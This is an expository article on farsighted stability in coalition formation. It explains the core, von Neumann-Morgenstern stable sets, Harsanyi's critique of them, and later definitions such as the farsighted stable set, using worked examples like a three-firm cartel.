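# Farsighted Stability in Coalition Formation: Harsanyi's Critique and the Theories That Followed

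## What do the core and the stable set say about which agreements last?

Farsighted stability is a family of ideas in game theory about which agreements last when the parties look ahead. Suppose several firms run a cartel, and two of them consider leaving to make their own deal. They could compare what they earn now with what they would earn the day after leaving, but they may care more about the final outcome, after the other firms have responded, perhaps with new deals. In 1974 the economist John Harsanyi argued that the leading theory of lasting agreements had overlooked this point, and a series of rival definitions followed.

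Harsanyi criticized a theory from *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. The theory's central idea is the stable set. A few years later, Donald Gillies introduced a simpler idea, the core, as a tool for studying stable sets. Both are meant to identify which of a group's possible agreements nobody has both the power and the wish to overturn.

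### Players, coalitions and what they can secure

A coalition is any non-empty group of players who can coordinate and make agreements among themselves. It can be a single player or all the players together, which is called the "grand coalition". *Coalition Formation*, a survey by the economists Ray and Vohra (2013), gives cartels, customs unions, lobbies and political parties as examples. Ray and Vohra assume that agreements are binding, and the theory does not examine how a court or a threat of retaliation enforces them. The remaining question is which agreements people reach.

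The usual starting point is the characteristic function, which lists what each coalition can secure for its members, whatever outsiders do. With transferable utility, each coalition S has one total worth, v(S), that its members can divide in any way, as people can divide money. Without transferable utility, the function gives each coalition a set of possible payoff combinations. For example, two students who share a room each enjoy it to some degree, but neither can give part of that enjoyment to the other.

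To work out what a coalition can secure "whatever outsiders do", von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that everyone else would try to hold it down. That is reasonable in a zero-sum game, where one side's loss is the other's gain. In other games, outsiders would rather help themselves than hurt anyone. Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that the wish to harm an opponent is "by no means obvious", in a passage reprinted in Ray's *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Coalition Formation* (2007), and rested their case on success in examples. Ray finds this unconvincing. He keeps the characteristic function for situations where one group's choices don't affect what others can earn, such as trading goods that people already own, and for those where the sum of payoffs is constant. Elsewhere he replaces it with a partition function, which lists what each coalition can secure given how the other players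 have grouped themselves.

### Objections and the core

In a game with transferable utility where the players can earn at least as much all together as in separate groups, the natural outcomes to study are the imputations. An imputation is an efficient division of the whole group's worth that gives each player at least what they can get alone.

A coalition has an objection to an outcome if it can move to a new one that makes all its members better off. Formally, coalition S has an objection to imputation y that leads to imputation x if xᵢ > yᵢ for every member i of S, and if the members' payoffs in x add up to no more than the coalition's worth, v(S). Many writers say instead that S "blocks" y, or that x "dominates" y. The core is the set of outcomes to which no coalition has an objection. With transferable utility, an imputation belongs to the core exactly when every coalition receives,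 in total, at least its worth.

The three-player majority game shows how demanding that test is. Each pair of players has a worth of 1, meaning that they can secure 1 and share it. All three together also have a worth of 1, and a player alone can secure 0. An imputation here is any three non-negative numbers that add up to 1. In every imputation, at least one player, say player 3, receives a positive amount c. Players 1 and 2 then receive 1 − c between them, but as a pair they can secure 1, so they can drop player 3 and each gain c/2. Every imputation therefore has an objection, and the core is empty. For example, two players can object to the equal division (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) by taking 1/2 each.

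The core is empty because the pairs are worth so much. Suppose each pair is worth α instead of 1, while all three players together are still worth 1. A core outcome must satisfy x₁ + x₂ ≥ α, x₁ + x₃ ≥ α and x₂ + x₃ ≥ α. Adding these gives 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≥ 3α. Since the payoffs sum to 1, a core outcome exists only if α ≤ 2/3, in which case the equal division is in the core.

Three people playing the majority game would presumably still divide the 1 somehow, but the core does not predict how. Forgó (2004), in *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory*, notes that the core can be empty for large classes of games, including the constant-sum games that von Neumann and Morgenstern studied most.

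### The stable set

In the majority game, players 1 and 2 can share equally, at (0.5, 0.5, 0). Players 2 and 3 have an objection that leads to (0, 0.6, 0.4). Players 1 and 3 then have an objection to that division, which leads to (0.5, 0, 0.5), so player 2, who gave up 0.5 for 0.6, ends with nothing. The first objection alone excludes the equal split from the core. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wanted an objection to count only if it led to an outcome that would itself stand.

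Ray and Vohra (2013), in *The Farsighted Stable Set*, set out the definition as two conditions on a set of outcomes, Z:

- *Internal stability.* No outcome in Z has an objection that leads to another outcome in Z.
- *External stability.* Every outcome outside Z has an objection that leads to some outcome in Z.

A set that meets both conditions is a stable set. In the majority game, the three equal splits between two players, each of which gives 0.5 to both members of a pair and nothing to the third player, form one. A player alone can secure nothing, so an objection needs at least two players who both gain. Moving from one of these splits to another benefits only one player, so the set is internally stable. For example, a move from the split between players 1 and 2 to the split between players 1 and 3 benefits player 3, leaves player 1 with the same share and makes player 2 worse off.

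In any imputation that is not an equal split between two players, at least two players receive less than 0.5. Otherwise two players would have at least 0.5 each, which would use up the whole 1 and make the division an equal split. The two who receive less than 0.5 can object by forming a pair and taking 0.5 each. The resulting division is in the set, so the set is externally stable.

This is the simplest case of what von Neumann and Morgenstern called a main simple solution. *Supplement to "The Farsighted Stable Set"* (Ray and Vohra, 2015) describes the general form. Each player is assigned a fixed amount, and the amounts in every minimal winning coalition (one that needs all its members to win) add up to 1. In each outcome in the set, the members of one such coalition receive their amounts and everyone else gets nothing. In the majority game, every player's amount is 0.5.

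Von Neumann and Morgenstern interpreted a stable set as a "standard of behavior", something like a convention that a society has come to accept. No coalition can replace one outcome that follows the convention with another that also follows it and that all its members prefer. For any outcome that breaks the convention, some coalition can bring about one that follows it and that all its members prefer. The convention behind the three equal splits is that two players form a pair and treat each other as equals, but it doesn't determine which pair forms. As Forgó explains, von Neumann and Morgenstern left that to bargaining ability, outside forces or chance.

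The same game has other stable sets, which single out one player. For example, one stable set consists of every division that gives player 3 a fixed amount c below 0.5 and splits the rest between players 1 and 2. Within this set, whatever player 1 gains player 2 loses, and player 3's payoff stays the same, so no pair can agree on a move. If a division outside the set gives player 3 more than c, players 1 and 2 can both gain by bringing player 3 back down to c. If it gives player 3 less than c, player 3 can offer 1 − c to whichever of the other two is worse off. That player has at most 0.5, and 1 − c is more than 0.5, so both gain. There is one such stable set for every choice of c and of the player to single out. Von Neumann and Morgenstern were not troubled by this multiplicity, because they thought different societies might settle on different conventions.

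### Why the definition is circular

Anyone can test a single imputation for membership of the core by going through the coalitions one at a time. No such test exists for the stable set. Whether an outcome belongs depends on whether the outcomes that people might object with belong, and that depends on further outcomes in the same way. Ray and Vohra put the contrast in two formulas. Let X be the set of all imputations, and let dom(A) be the set of imputations to which some coalition has an objection leading to a member of A. Then

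core = X − dom(X), while a stable set is any Z for which Z = X − dom(Z).

Z stands on both sides of the second formula, so one can only propose a whole set and check it.

The definition of the stable set is deliberately circular. An objection is serious if the outcome it leads to will last, and an outcome will last if nobody has a serious objection to it. Defining either without the other means stopping at some arbitrary point. The core stops at the first step, because any objection rules an outcome out. Some later theories add a round of counter-objections but leave those untested. Von Neumann and Morgenstern avoided an arbitrary stopping point by settling the status of all outcomes together.

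A stable set must contain the whole core, because every outcome outside a stable set faces at least one objection and core outcomes face none. A stable set may also contain outcomes outside the core. In one example, a seller has an item that is worthless to the seller, and two buyers each value it at 1. The seller can secure 1 with either buyer or with both, and every other coalition can secure 0. The core is the single outcome (1, 0, 0), in which the seller takes everything. If either buyer gets anything, the seller and the other buyer together get less than 1 and can object.

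One stable set in this market consists of every division that treats the two buyers alike, as though they had a convention against outbidding each other. It includes (1, 0, 0), as every stable set must, and also (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). The seller and the first buyer can object to the second division by moving to (0.6, 0.4, 0), which lies outside the set because it treats the buyers differently. The seller and the second buyer can then object and move to, say, (0.62, 0.19, 0.19), which leaves the first buyer with less than the original 0.25. According to Ray and Vohra, von Neumann and Morgenstern presumed that an outcome like (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) should still be called stable because the objection to it brings no lasting benefit.

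Choosing a different stable set does not always avoid such outcomes. *A Counterexample in Game Theory* (Lucas, 1967) describes a five-player game with exactly one stable set, which is strictly larger than the core.

Many games have several stable sets, and some have none. Von Neumann and Morgenstern regarded the second possibility as a grave threat. In a passage that Ray and Vohra quote, they wrote that there could be "no concessions as regards existence" and that a single failure would call for a fundamental change in the theory. They proved existence for three-player games, and Olga Bondareva and two colleagues did so for four-player games in 1979. *A game with no solution* (Lucas, 1968) presents a ten-player game with transferable utility that has no stable set. *The Proof That a Game May Not Have a Solution* (Lucas, 1968), a longer memorandum for the RAND Corporation, gives the proof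 in detail.

### States and effectivity

An imputation records only payoffs. When one coalition moves and others respond, it also matters who has joined with whom, so later work mostly uses states instead. A state divides the players into coalitions and gives each player a payoff, and each coalition must be able to secure its members' payoffs. In the majority game, one state has players 1 and 2 as a pair with 0.5 each and player 3 alone with 0. Another state has all three players in a single coalition with the same payoffs.

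Effectivity specifies which coalitions can change one state into another. Ray and Vohra write E(x, y) for the collection of coalitions that can turn state x into state y, which may be empty. This collection depends on what is physically possible and on the laws or voting rules in force. If a change requires unanimity, only the grand coalition is effective, while under majority rule any majority is. If renegotiating a contract requires its signatories' consent, every effective coalition must include them.

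In this framework, a coalition T has an objection to state x if T belongs to E(x, y) for some state y in which every member of T is better off. The definitions of the core and the stable set carry over, with states in place of imputations. The three equal splits of the majority game become six states, because in each split the third player may either stand alone or belong to the grand coalition and receive nothing. Ray and Vohra observe that using states makes no substantive difference to these two concepts, provided that every coalition may choose freely among the payoffs it can secure. An objection takes a single step, and the players who make it consider only their own payoffs.

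## What did Harsanyi object to?

A stable set can contain an outcome x even if some coalition S has an objection to it and can move to another outcome, y. Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered x safe as long as another coalition can then replace y with a stable outcome z. Harsanyi (1974), in *An Equilibrium-Point Interpretation of Stable Sets and a Proposed Alternative Definition*, argued that this does not follow, because the members of S will end up at z and should compare x with z. If they prefer z, the prospect of the further move gives them a good reason to move to y, which may have been "only a ruse", as Ray and Vohra put it.

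Sometimes the defense of x holds. In the market with one seller and two buyers, a buyer who joins the seller in objecting to (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) ends up with less than 0.25 once the players return to a stable division, so the buyer has no reason to object.

Xue (1996), in *Coalitional Stability in Strategic Situations*, gives a four-player game, suggested by Ron Holzman, in which the defense fails. Any coalition of three or four players can secure 1, as can players 3 and 4 together. A pair made up of player 1 or 2 and player 3 or 4 can secure 0.5. Every other coalition can secure nothing. One stable set of this game has seven outcomes, including x and z below.

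| Outcome | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 | In the stable set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Yes |
| y | 0 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.375 | No |
| z | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |

Players 2 and 4 both prefer z to x, but they cannot move there directly, because z gives them 0.75 together and as a pair they can secure only 0.5. Player 1 could help them, since any three players can secure 1, but player 1 gets 0.25 at both x and z and so gains nothing by helping. Players 2 and 4 therefore move first to y, where they share 0.5 and player 1 has nothing. Player 1 then gains by joining them in a move to z. No other outcome in the stable set can replace y, and none gives player 1, 2 or 4 more than z does. Players 2 and 4 can therefore expect to finish at z, so x is not safe.

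The ruse works because y leaves player 1 with nothing. Theorists later disputed whether players 2 and 4 should have that much control over an outsider's payoff.

### From the stable set to the core

Harsanyi's target was the stable set. Nobody needs to defend a core outcome by saying that an objection to it would not last, because a core outcome faces no objections. It may still be vulnerable to a coalition that is willing to lose at first. Xue shows this with a very small example, which Ray and Vohra repeat in their survey with larger payoffs. There are two players and three states:

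- In state a, each player gets 1. Only player 1 can leave, by moving to b.
- In state b, each player gets 0. Only player 2 can leave, by moving to c.
- In state c, each player gets 10, and nobody can leave.

Player 1 has no objection to a, because b gives player 1 a lower payoff. Nobody can object to c, but player 2 objects to b, so the core consists of a and c. These two states also form the only stable set, because a stable set must contain the core and cannot also contain b, which player 2 would leave for c. But if player 1 thinks one step further, player 1 will leave a, because player 2 will then move from b to c, and player 1 will have given up 1 only briefly to get 10.

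Harsanyi argued that the ordinary definition of an objection is too weak because it leaves out moves that benefit a player only later, so it counts some states as stable even though a farsighted player would abandon them.

### Myopia and inconsistency

A different complaint about the core is that it excludes too much, because an objection counts even if it leads to an outcome that is itself unstable. Ray raised this problem in *Credible Coalitions and the Core* (1989), as did Joseph Greenberg in *The Theory of Social Situations* (1990).

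Changing the payoffs in the three-state example shows the difference. Let state a still give 1 to each player, but let b give 2 to player 1 and 0 to player 2, and let c give 0 to player 1 and 2 to player 2. Player 1 now has an objection to a, so a is not in the core. But player 2 would respond by moving from b to c, leaving player 1 with 0, so a farsighted player 1 stays at a. The stable set, which consists of a and c, gives the right answer this time because the only objection to a leads to b, which is outside the set.

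The first fault is that players are myopic and look only at the next state. The second is inconsistency, because proposed outcomes have to withstand objections but the objections themselves do not. Vohra and Ray (2018), in *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set*, credit von Neumann and Morgenstern with solving the second problem and accept Harsanyi's point that the first remained. The two faults also have different remedies. Addressing inconsistency means checking whether the objection itself would last. Xue points out that a farsighted coalition does not need its objection to last, as long as the outcome it eventually leads to does.

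Inconsistency can also be harmless. Ray proved this for games in which only members of the objecting coalition can upset its plans. In his definition, every one-player coalition is credible, and a larger coalition is credible if it can secure some division for its members to which no smaller credible coalition inside it objects. When only credible coalitions may object, the surviving outcomes are exactly the core, the same outcomes that survive when any coalition may object.

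To prove this, suppose a coalition S has an objection to outcome h but is not credible. Then some credible coalition T inside S has an objection to S's proposal. The members of T do better under T's objection than under S's proposal, which already gave them more than h. So the credible coalition T also has an objection to h.

The result depends on the next objection coming from within the coalition that made the first one. In the majority game, players 1 and 2 can share 1 equally, and neither can do better alone, so the pair passes Ray's test for credibility. The main threat to their agreement is a better offer from player 3 to one of them, but the test leaves out coalitions that include an outsider. The result also does not extend to a cartel in which each firm's profit depends on how the others group themselves. Ray and Vohra find that inconsistency cannot be ignored in that case.

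### The bargaining game behind the argument

Harsanyi supported his informal argument with a model. To a game with transferable utility, he added a bargaining game in which the players negotiate over how to divide the payoffs. A division is stationary if the players accept it and stop bargaining once someone proposes it. The players' strategies determine which divisions are stationary. He suggested defining a stable set as the set of all stationary divisions, assuming the strategies form what he called a canonical equilibrium. In any equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Stability then follows from how the players choose to bargain, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern had defined it by two conditions on a set.

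The model does not always yield von Neumann and Morgenstern's stable sets, but it does in two cases. One is a class that Harsanyi called absolutely stable games, where roundabout routes make no difference. The other can arise in any game, if the players adopt strategies that deliberately discourage such routes. A stable set in the original sense can therefore still describe rational bargainers, but in general only if they share a practice of discouraging roundabout routes, an assumption that von Neumann and Morgenstern had not stated.

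Harsanyi's name for a roundabout route was "indirect dominance", and he considered two versions of it:

- *Gains at every step.* Each coalition that moves must prefer the final outcome to the one it leaves, and its own move must also make its members better off immediately.
- *Final gains only.* Each coalition that moves must prefer the final outcome to the one it leaves. What its members receive in between does not matter.

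The main part of the paper uses the first version. At the end, Harsanyi briefly discusses a modified bargaining game in which players may accept lower provisional payoffs if they expect the move to raise their final payoffs. This corresponds to the second version, which later writers call a farsighted objection.

Players 2 and 4 in Holzman's game meet both requirements, since they gain at y and again at z. Player 1 in the three-state example meets only the second, because their payoff drops from 1 to 0 before rising to 10. The first version can never dislodge a core outcome. It requires the coalition that starts the chain to gain immediately, so that coalition must have an ordinary objection, and a core outcome faces none. Harsanyi's reasoning can therefore dislodge a core outcome only if players are willing to take a temporary loss.

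Ray and Vohra think he was right to drop the immediate gain, which they call extraneous. If payoffs along the way do matter, they would rather count all of them, in a model where players collect payoffs over time.

Both versions of the repair use the new kind of objection in the old conditions of internal and external stability. Suppose x belongs to the redefined set, and a coalition moves from x to y because it expects to finish at another member, z, that it prefers. The moves from x through y to z would then be an indirect objection from one member of the set to another, which internal stability rules out. Xue concludes that Harsanyi's criticism applies to the ordinary definition of an objection but not to the two stability conditions.

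### Why three players are a special case

Harsanyi proved that in three-player games, any imputation that indirectly dominates another under the first version of the definition also dominates it directly. The stable sets in these games are therefore the same as von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

Only pairs can move, because a player who moves alone cannot gain immediately, and all three cannot gain at once when the total stays the same. Suppose players 1 and 2 move from x to y, and players 2 and 3 then move from y to z. Player 3 gains from the second move, so players 1 and 2 together receive less at z than at y. Since they could secure their payoffs at y, they can also secure their payoffs at z. If both prefer z to x, they can therefore move directly from x to z. Longer chains can be shortened in the same way, one step at a time.

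This argument fails when there are four players. In Holzman's game, the move from y to z lowers player 3's payoff. Players 2 and 4 together receive more at z than at y, and more than they could have secured as a pair.

In the last paragraph of his paper, Harsanyi asserted that the theorem remains true when only final gains matter. Ray and Vohra showed that it does not. Consider three players who can secure 1 together, 0.5 as any pair and nothing alone. The equal division gives each pair 2/3, which is more than its worth, so it is in the core and nobody has an ordinary objection to it. But the second version allows this chain:

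1. Player 3 moves alone from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1, 0, 0).
2. Player 2 moves alone to (0, 0, 1).
3. Players 1 and 2 move together to (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), taking the 0.5 that they can secure as a pair.

Player 3 gives up 1/3 and finishes with 0.5. Player 2 has nothing when moving alone and finishes with 0.25. Players 1 and 2 have nothing before the last move. Everyone who moves prefers the final division to the one they leave, so the chain is a farsighted objection to the equal division. The first version excludes this chain because neither player 3 nor player 2 gains immediately from moving alone.

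The two theories also have no stable set in common here. Every stable set in the original sense contains the whole core, including the equal division. Ray and Vohra point out that in a game like this one, a stable set based on the second version never contains a division that gives every smaller coalition more than its worth, as the equal division does. But besides foresight, the chain above requires that player 3 be able to hand everything to player 1, and that player 2 then be able to hand it all back to player 3.

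## How does a farsighted deviation work, step by step?

A farsighted objection is any chain of moves in which each coalition can make its move and all its members prefer the final division to the one they are leaving. Player 3's chain against the equal division had to meet both conditions at each of its three moves.

### The farsighted objection

Write uᵢ(x) for player i's payoff at state x. A farsighted objection to x that leads to y consists of a list of states y₀, y₁, …, yₘ, with y₀ = x and yₘ = y, and a list of coalitions T₁, …, Tₘ. For every step k from 1 to m, two conditions hold:

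- *Power.* Tₖ belongs to E(yₖ₋₁, yₖ), so it can turn yₖ₋₁ into yₖ.
- *Final gain.* uᵢ(y) > uᵢ(yₖ₋₁) for every member i of Tₖ.

In a farsighted deviation from x to y, T₁ moves from x to y₁, T₂ moves from y₁ to y₂, and so on until Tₘ moves to y. Each coalition has the power to make its move, and each of its members gets more at y than at the state from which the coalition moves. An ordinary objection is a farsighted deviation with a single move.

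The chain of moves can be any length. In *Farsighted Coalitional Stability*, Chwe (1993) describes a coalition that considers the possible reaction to its move, then the reaction to that reaction, and so on without limit. His formal version of Harsanyi's idea became the standard one.

A coalition compares the final state only with the state it moves from. It ignores what its members had when the chain began, so players 1 and 2 take part in player 3's chain even though they finish with 0.25 instead of their original 1/3. Ignoring the payoffs in intermediate states, as in Harsanyi's second version, is reasonable if the players pass through those states quickly.

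Every member of a moving coalition must strictly gain. Kimya (2022), in *Coalition Formation Under Dominance Invariance*, notes that the resulting theories would change significantly if some members only had to be no worse off. But a coalition need not choose its best move. Dutta and Vohra, in *Rational expectations and farsighted stability*, examine chains in which each coalition eventually gains but might have gained more by moving elsewhere.

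If there are finitely many states, one can find all the farsighted objections that lead to a given state y by working backwards. The procedure first marks y. It then marks any state from which a coalition whose members all prefer y to that state can move to a marked state, and repeats this step until there are no new states to mark. Every marked state other than y has a farsighted objection leading to y. In the original three-state example, with final state c, this procedure marks b and then a.

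### The farsighted stable set

The prospect of reaching y is a poor reason to leave x if the players will not stay at y. A farsighted objection is therefore only half of a theory, and the other half has to settle which final states last. The farsighted stable set does this with the two conditions that von Neumann and Morgenstern used. For any effectivity rule, a set of states Z is a farsighted stable set if it has these properties:

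- *Internal stability.* No state in Z has a farsighted objection that leads to another state in Z.
- *External stability.* Every state outside Z has a farsighted objection that leads to some state in Z.

If X is the set of all states, and fdom(Z) is the set of states from which a farsighted objection leads to a member of Z, the two conditions together mean that Z = X − fdom(Z).

Under this definition, a coalition cannot profit from the kind of ruse Harsanyi described. Suppose coalition T moves from a state x in Z to a state w outside Z. External stability guarantees a farsighted objection to w that leads to some state y in Z. If every member of T preferred y to x, T's move followed by that objection would be a farsighted objection to x leading to y, which internal stability rules out.

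This argument, from Ray and Vohra's survey, applies to every farsighted objection that leads from w back into Z, so T cannot do better with a different one. It also depends on ignoring immediate payoffs. If each coalition had to gain at once, T's move to w might not be allowed, and then the longer chain would not count.

A state in Z may still face farsighted objections, as long as they all lead outside Z, so the definition is as circular as von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

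### A cartel of three firms

Ray and Vohra use three identical firms that sell the same product to illustrate the difference foresight makes. A unit costs 2 to produce, and its price is 14 minus the total quantity sold. Each seller, whether a single firm or a cartel, chooses the quantity that maximizes its own profit given what the others sell. With m sellers, each sells 12/(m + 1) units at a profit of 12/(m + 1) per unit, and so earns 144/(m + 1)² in total. A seller therefore earns 36 if it is the only one, 16 if there are two and 9 if there are three. Firms in a cartel share its profit equally.

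| State | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand cartel | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Firm 1 alone, firms 2 and 3 together | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Firm 2 alone, firms 1 and 3 together | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Firm 3 alone, firms 1 and 2 together | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| All separate | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Suppose any firm may leave a cartel, and firms may merge if all those involved agree. When one firm leaves, the others stay together until someone makes another move.

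Firm 1 has an ordinary objection to the grand cartel, because leaving raises its profit from 12 to 16. That leaves firm 2 in a pair with firm 3, where it earns 8, and it can earn 9 by leaving. Once all three firms are separate, they can merge and raise each firm's profit from 9 back to 12. Every state has an ordinary objection, so the core is empty.

There is also no stable set in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. A stable set containing the grand cartel would have to exclude every other state. But nobody can object to a state with a pair by moving directly to the grand cartel, because the firm on its own would have to agree and would fall from 16 to 12. A stable set without the grand cartel would have to contain the state in which all firms are separate, since the only objection to that state is a move to the grand cartel. It would then have to exclude the states with a pair, leaving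 only the state in which all are separate, which no firm prefers to the grand cartel.

Foresight makes it possible to get from a pair back to the grand cartel. When firm 1 is alone and earns 16, the chain has two moves:

1. Firm 2 leaves firm 3. It earned 8 in the pair and expects to finish with 12.
2. All three firms, now earning 9 each, merge and earn 12 each.

Firm 1 would have refused to merge while it was earning 16, but it agrees once firm 2's departure cuts its profit to 9. The same chain works from the other two states with a pair, and when all the firms are separate, the merger alone is enough. The grand cartel therefore farsightedly dominates every other state, meaning that each has a farsighted objection leading to the grand cartel. This makes the set containing only the grand cartel externally stable, and the set is internally stable because it contains just one state.

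It is also the only farsighted stable set. A state with one firm alone against a pair does not farsightedly dominate complete separation. The two firms in the pair would finish with 8 instead of 9, so they would not make the first move, and the third firm cannot merge by itself. Only the grand cartel farsightedly dominates complete separation, so a farsighted stable set without the grand cartel would have to contain complete separation. Internal stability would then exclude the states with a pair, since a firm in a pair gains by leaving. But no firm would give up 12 to finish with 9, so the set would violate external stability because nothing in it would dominate the grand cartel. Every farsighted stable set must therefore contain the grand cartel, and internal stability excludes any state that the grand cartel dominates.

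Firm 1's departure is still a farsighted objection to the grand cartel, since it raises the firm's payoff from 12 to 16 in a single move. It does not make the grand cartel unstable, because the state it leads to is itself unstable, and when the firms move from there back to a stable state, firm 1 gets 12 again. The departure also shows that two successive farsighted objections do not always combine into one. There is a farsighted objection from the grand cartel to firm 1 standing alone, and another from there to complete separation, but none from the grand cartel to complete separation.

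*Coalitions, Agreements and Efficiency* (Diamantoudi and Xue, 2002) extended an earlier theory, in which coalitions can only split, by allowing any coalition to form. Its result on efficient agreements also covers larger cartels. But the grand coalition is not always the only farsighted stable set. In a public-goods example from Ray and Vohra, three players get 12 each if all cooperate and 6 each if all are separate. If two of them form a pair, they get 7 each and the third gets 16. The only important change is that members of a pair now do better than they would if everyone were separate. The grand coalition is still a farsighted stable set by itself, but so is each of the three states with a pair. If player 2 is alone, for example, player 1 can leave player 3. Players 2 and 3 will then form a pair because each prefers 7 to 6, and player 1 will get 16. The definition does not determine which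 of the four sets to expect.

### Labelling states one by one

In some games, one can build the farsighted stable set without first guessing the whole of it. Ray and Vohra do this by giving states one of two labels:

1. Label a state admissible if it has no farsighted objection. Call the set of these states A₀.
2. Label a state inadmissible if it has a farsighted objection that leads to a state in A₀. Call the set of these states I₀.
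3. Label a state admissible if every farsighted objection to it leads to a state in I₀. These states, together with those in A₀, form A₁.
4. Let I₁ be the states that have a farsighted objection leading to a state in A₁, and go on in the same way.

The sets of admissible and inadmissible states can only grow, and no state ever receives both labels. Ray and Vohra call the set of all states that end up admissible the farsighted core. (Some other writers use that name for A₀ alone.)

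The altered three-state example shows why one round may not be enough. The payoffs are (1, 1) at a, (2, 0) at b and (0, 2) at c. Nobody can leave c, so it is admissible at once. State b is inadmissible because player 2 will leave it for c. The only farsighted objection to a is player 1's profitable move to b. Because b is inadmissible, a becomes admissible in the second round, and the farsighted core consists of a and c.

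If every state receives a label, the farsighted core is the unique farsighted stable set. It is internally stable because farsighted objections to admissible states lead only to inadmissible ones. It is externally stable because every inadmissible state has a farsighted objection that leads to an admissible state.

To show that there is no other farsighted stable set, let K be any such set. K must contain A₀, because no state in K can dominate a state in A₀. Internal stability then excludes I₀ from K. Every farsighted objection to a state in A₁ therefore leads to a state outside K, so external stability requires K to contain A₁ too. Repeating the argument shows that K contains every admissible state and no inadmissible ones. If all states have labels, K must be the farsighted core.

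Some states may remain unlabelled. An unlabelled state always has a farsighted objection leading to another unlabelled state, so in a game with finitely many states, some of these objections must form a cycle. This happens in the cartel when firms can merge. Every state then has a farsighted objection, so A₀ is empty and the labelling never starts. The farsighted core is empty too, even though there is exactly one farsighted stable set. A complete labelling is therefore sufficient for a unique farsighted stable set, but not necessary.

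A cycle can also leave a game with no farsighted stable set. In a well-known example, three people can form only one pair of roommates. Kimya gives the payoffs as follows:

| Who shares | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

When persons 1 and 3 share, persons 1 and 2 both gain by forming a pair. Persons 2 and 3 then gain by forming a pair, after which persons 1 and 3 gain by pairing up again. Looking further ahead does not break this cycle. Persons 1 and 2 would not start a chain that ended with 2 and 3 sharing, because person 1's payoff would fall from 1 to 0. The other two-step chains fail for the same reason. Any set containing two of these arrangements violates internal stability because one dominates the other, and any single arrangement violates external stability because it leaves one of the others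 undominated.

Kimya shows that such failures cannot occur when two conditions hold. First, a state has a farsighted objection leading to y exactly when it has an ordinary objection leading to y. Second, there is no endless chain of ordinary objections. There is then exactly one farsighted stable set, and if the number of states is finite, a repeated calculation much like the labelling finds it. The conditions are demanding, and Kimya also shows that among games with transferable utility, only trivial ones satisfy the first.

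### When coalitions can only split

The labelling always works if the only possible move is for part of a coalition to leave it. Ray and Vohra suggest that this restriction may suit situations where coalitions, once formed, can no longer communicate with one another. Every move then increases the number of coalitions, so no cycle is possible. Labelling starts with the state in which all players are separate, which is admissible because nobody can move. The states with one coalition fewer can be labelled next, because every objection to them leads to a state that already has a label, and so on up to the grand coalition.

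For the cartel without mergers, this gives:

- *All separate* is admissible, because no further split is possible.
- *One firm alone against a pair* is inadmissible, because either member of the pair gains by leaving.
- *The grand cartel* is admissible. A firm that leaves would like to keep 16, but that state is inadmissible, and no firm would leave in order to finish with 9.

The farsighted core therefore consists of the grand cartel and complete separation, and it is also the unique farsighted stable set. Complete separation is stable because the ban on mergers prevents the firms from leaving it. The ordinary core contains only complete separation, because firm 1's immediate gain is enough to exclude the grand cartel.

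The two cores differ because firm 1's profit depends on whether firms 2 and 3 stay together. Ray and Vohra prove that the core and the farsighted core are the same when coalitions can only split and do not affect what other coalitions can secure. They assume that any part of a coalition may leave and divide what it can secure as it likes, that the remaining members stay together at first, and that payoffs in other coalitions do not change.

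One half of the proof shows that a core state has no farsighted objection. Suppose coalition T starts a chain that leads from a core state x to a state y that all its members prefer. Since coalitions can only split, some coalition T′ at y consists entirely of members of T. T′ can secure its payoffs at y whatever the others do, so it could have left at x and taken them immediately. That would be an ordinary objection to x, which is impossible because x is in the core.

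The other half shows that every state outside the core has a farsighted objection leading to a core state. At such a state, some coalition contains a group with an ordinary objection. A smallest such group leaves. No smaller group inside it can object to its new division, because that smaller group would also have had an objection to the original state. If a group among the members left behind has an objection, a smallest such group leaves too, and this repeats until no group has one. Each departing group keeps what it took, so it prefers the final state to the one it left. The final state is in the core and therefore admissible, so the original state is inadmissible.

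Ray and Vohra present this as the counterpart, for states with several coalitions, of Ray and Greenberg's results about the core. Those results showed that requiring objections to be credible leaves the core unchanged. Foresight also leaves it unchanged here, and in both cases this is because all later moves come from inside existing coalitions.

That restriction changes which divisions are stable in the game where three players can secure 1 together and any pair can secure 0.5. Player 3's chain could dislodge the equal division only because players 1 and 2 formed a coalition after player 2 had moved alone. If coalitions can only split, player 3 gets nothing by leaving and has no way to recover, so the equal division is stable. An unequal division such as (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) is still unstable, because players 2 and 3 can leave together and take 0.25 each, which leaves player 1 with nothing. The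 three players then have only 0.5 between them instead of 1, but the resulting state is in both cores because they cannot merge again.

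## Who decides what outsiders get while the moves are under way?

In the three-player game with pairs worth 0.5, player 3's chain against the equal division began oddly, with player 3 moving alone yet giving everything to player 1. Player 3 could do this because each step in the chain was an imputation, and a coalition that picks a new imputation also picks what everyone else gets.

### A convenience that was harmless at first

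Von Neumann and Morgenstern let a coalition S move to any imputation y in which its own members' payoffs add up to no more than v(S). The outsiders' payoffs in y were placeholders. Ray and Vohra explain that including them kept all outcomes in the same form, which made the theory simpler to write down. The outsiders might not be able to obtain what y gives them. For example, the imputation at the end of player 3's chain gives player 3 a payoff of 0.5, which player 3 cannot secure alone.

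Who sets outsiders' payoffs makes no real difference to ordinary objections, because the members of S compare their own payoffs before and after one move, and nobody moves after them. In a chain of moves, however, outsiders' payoffs at each step determine whether they will take the next one. A player who has 0.3 will not help reach an outcome that gives them 0.25, but a player who has nothing will. A coalition that can set outsiders' payoffs can therefore make them willing to continue the chain.

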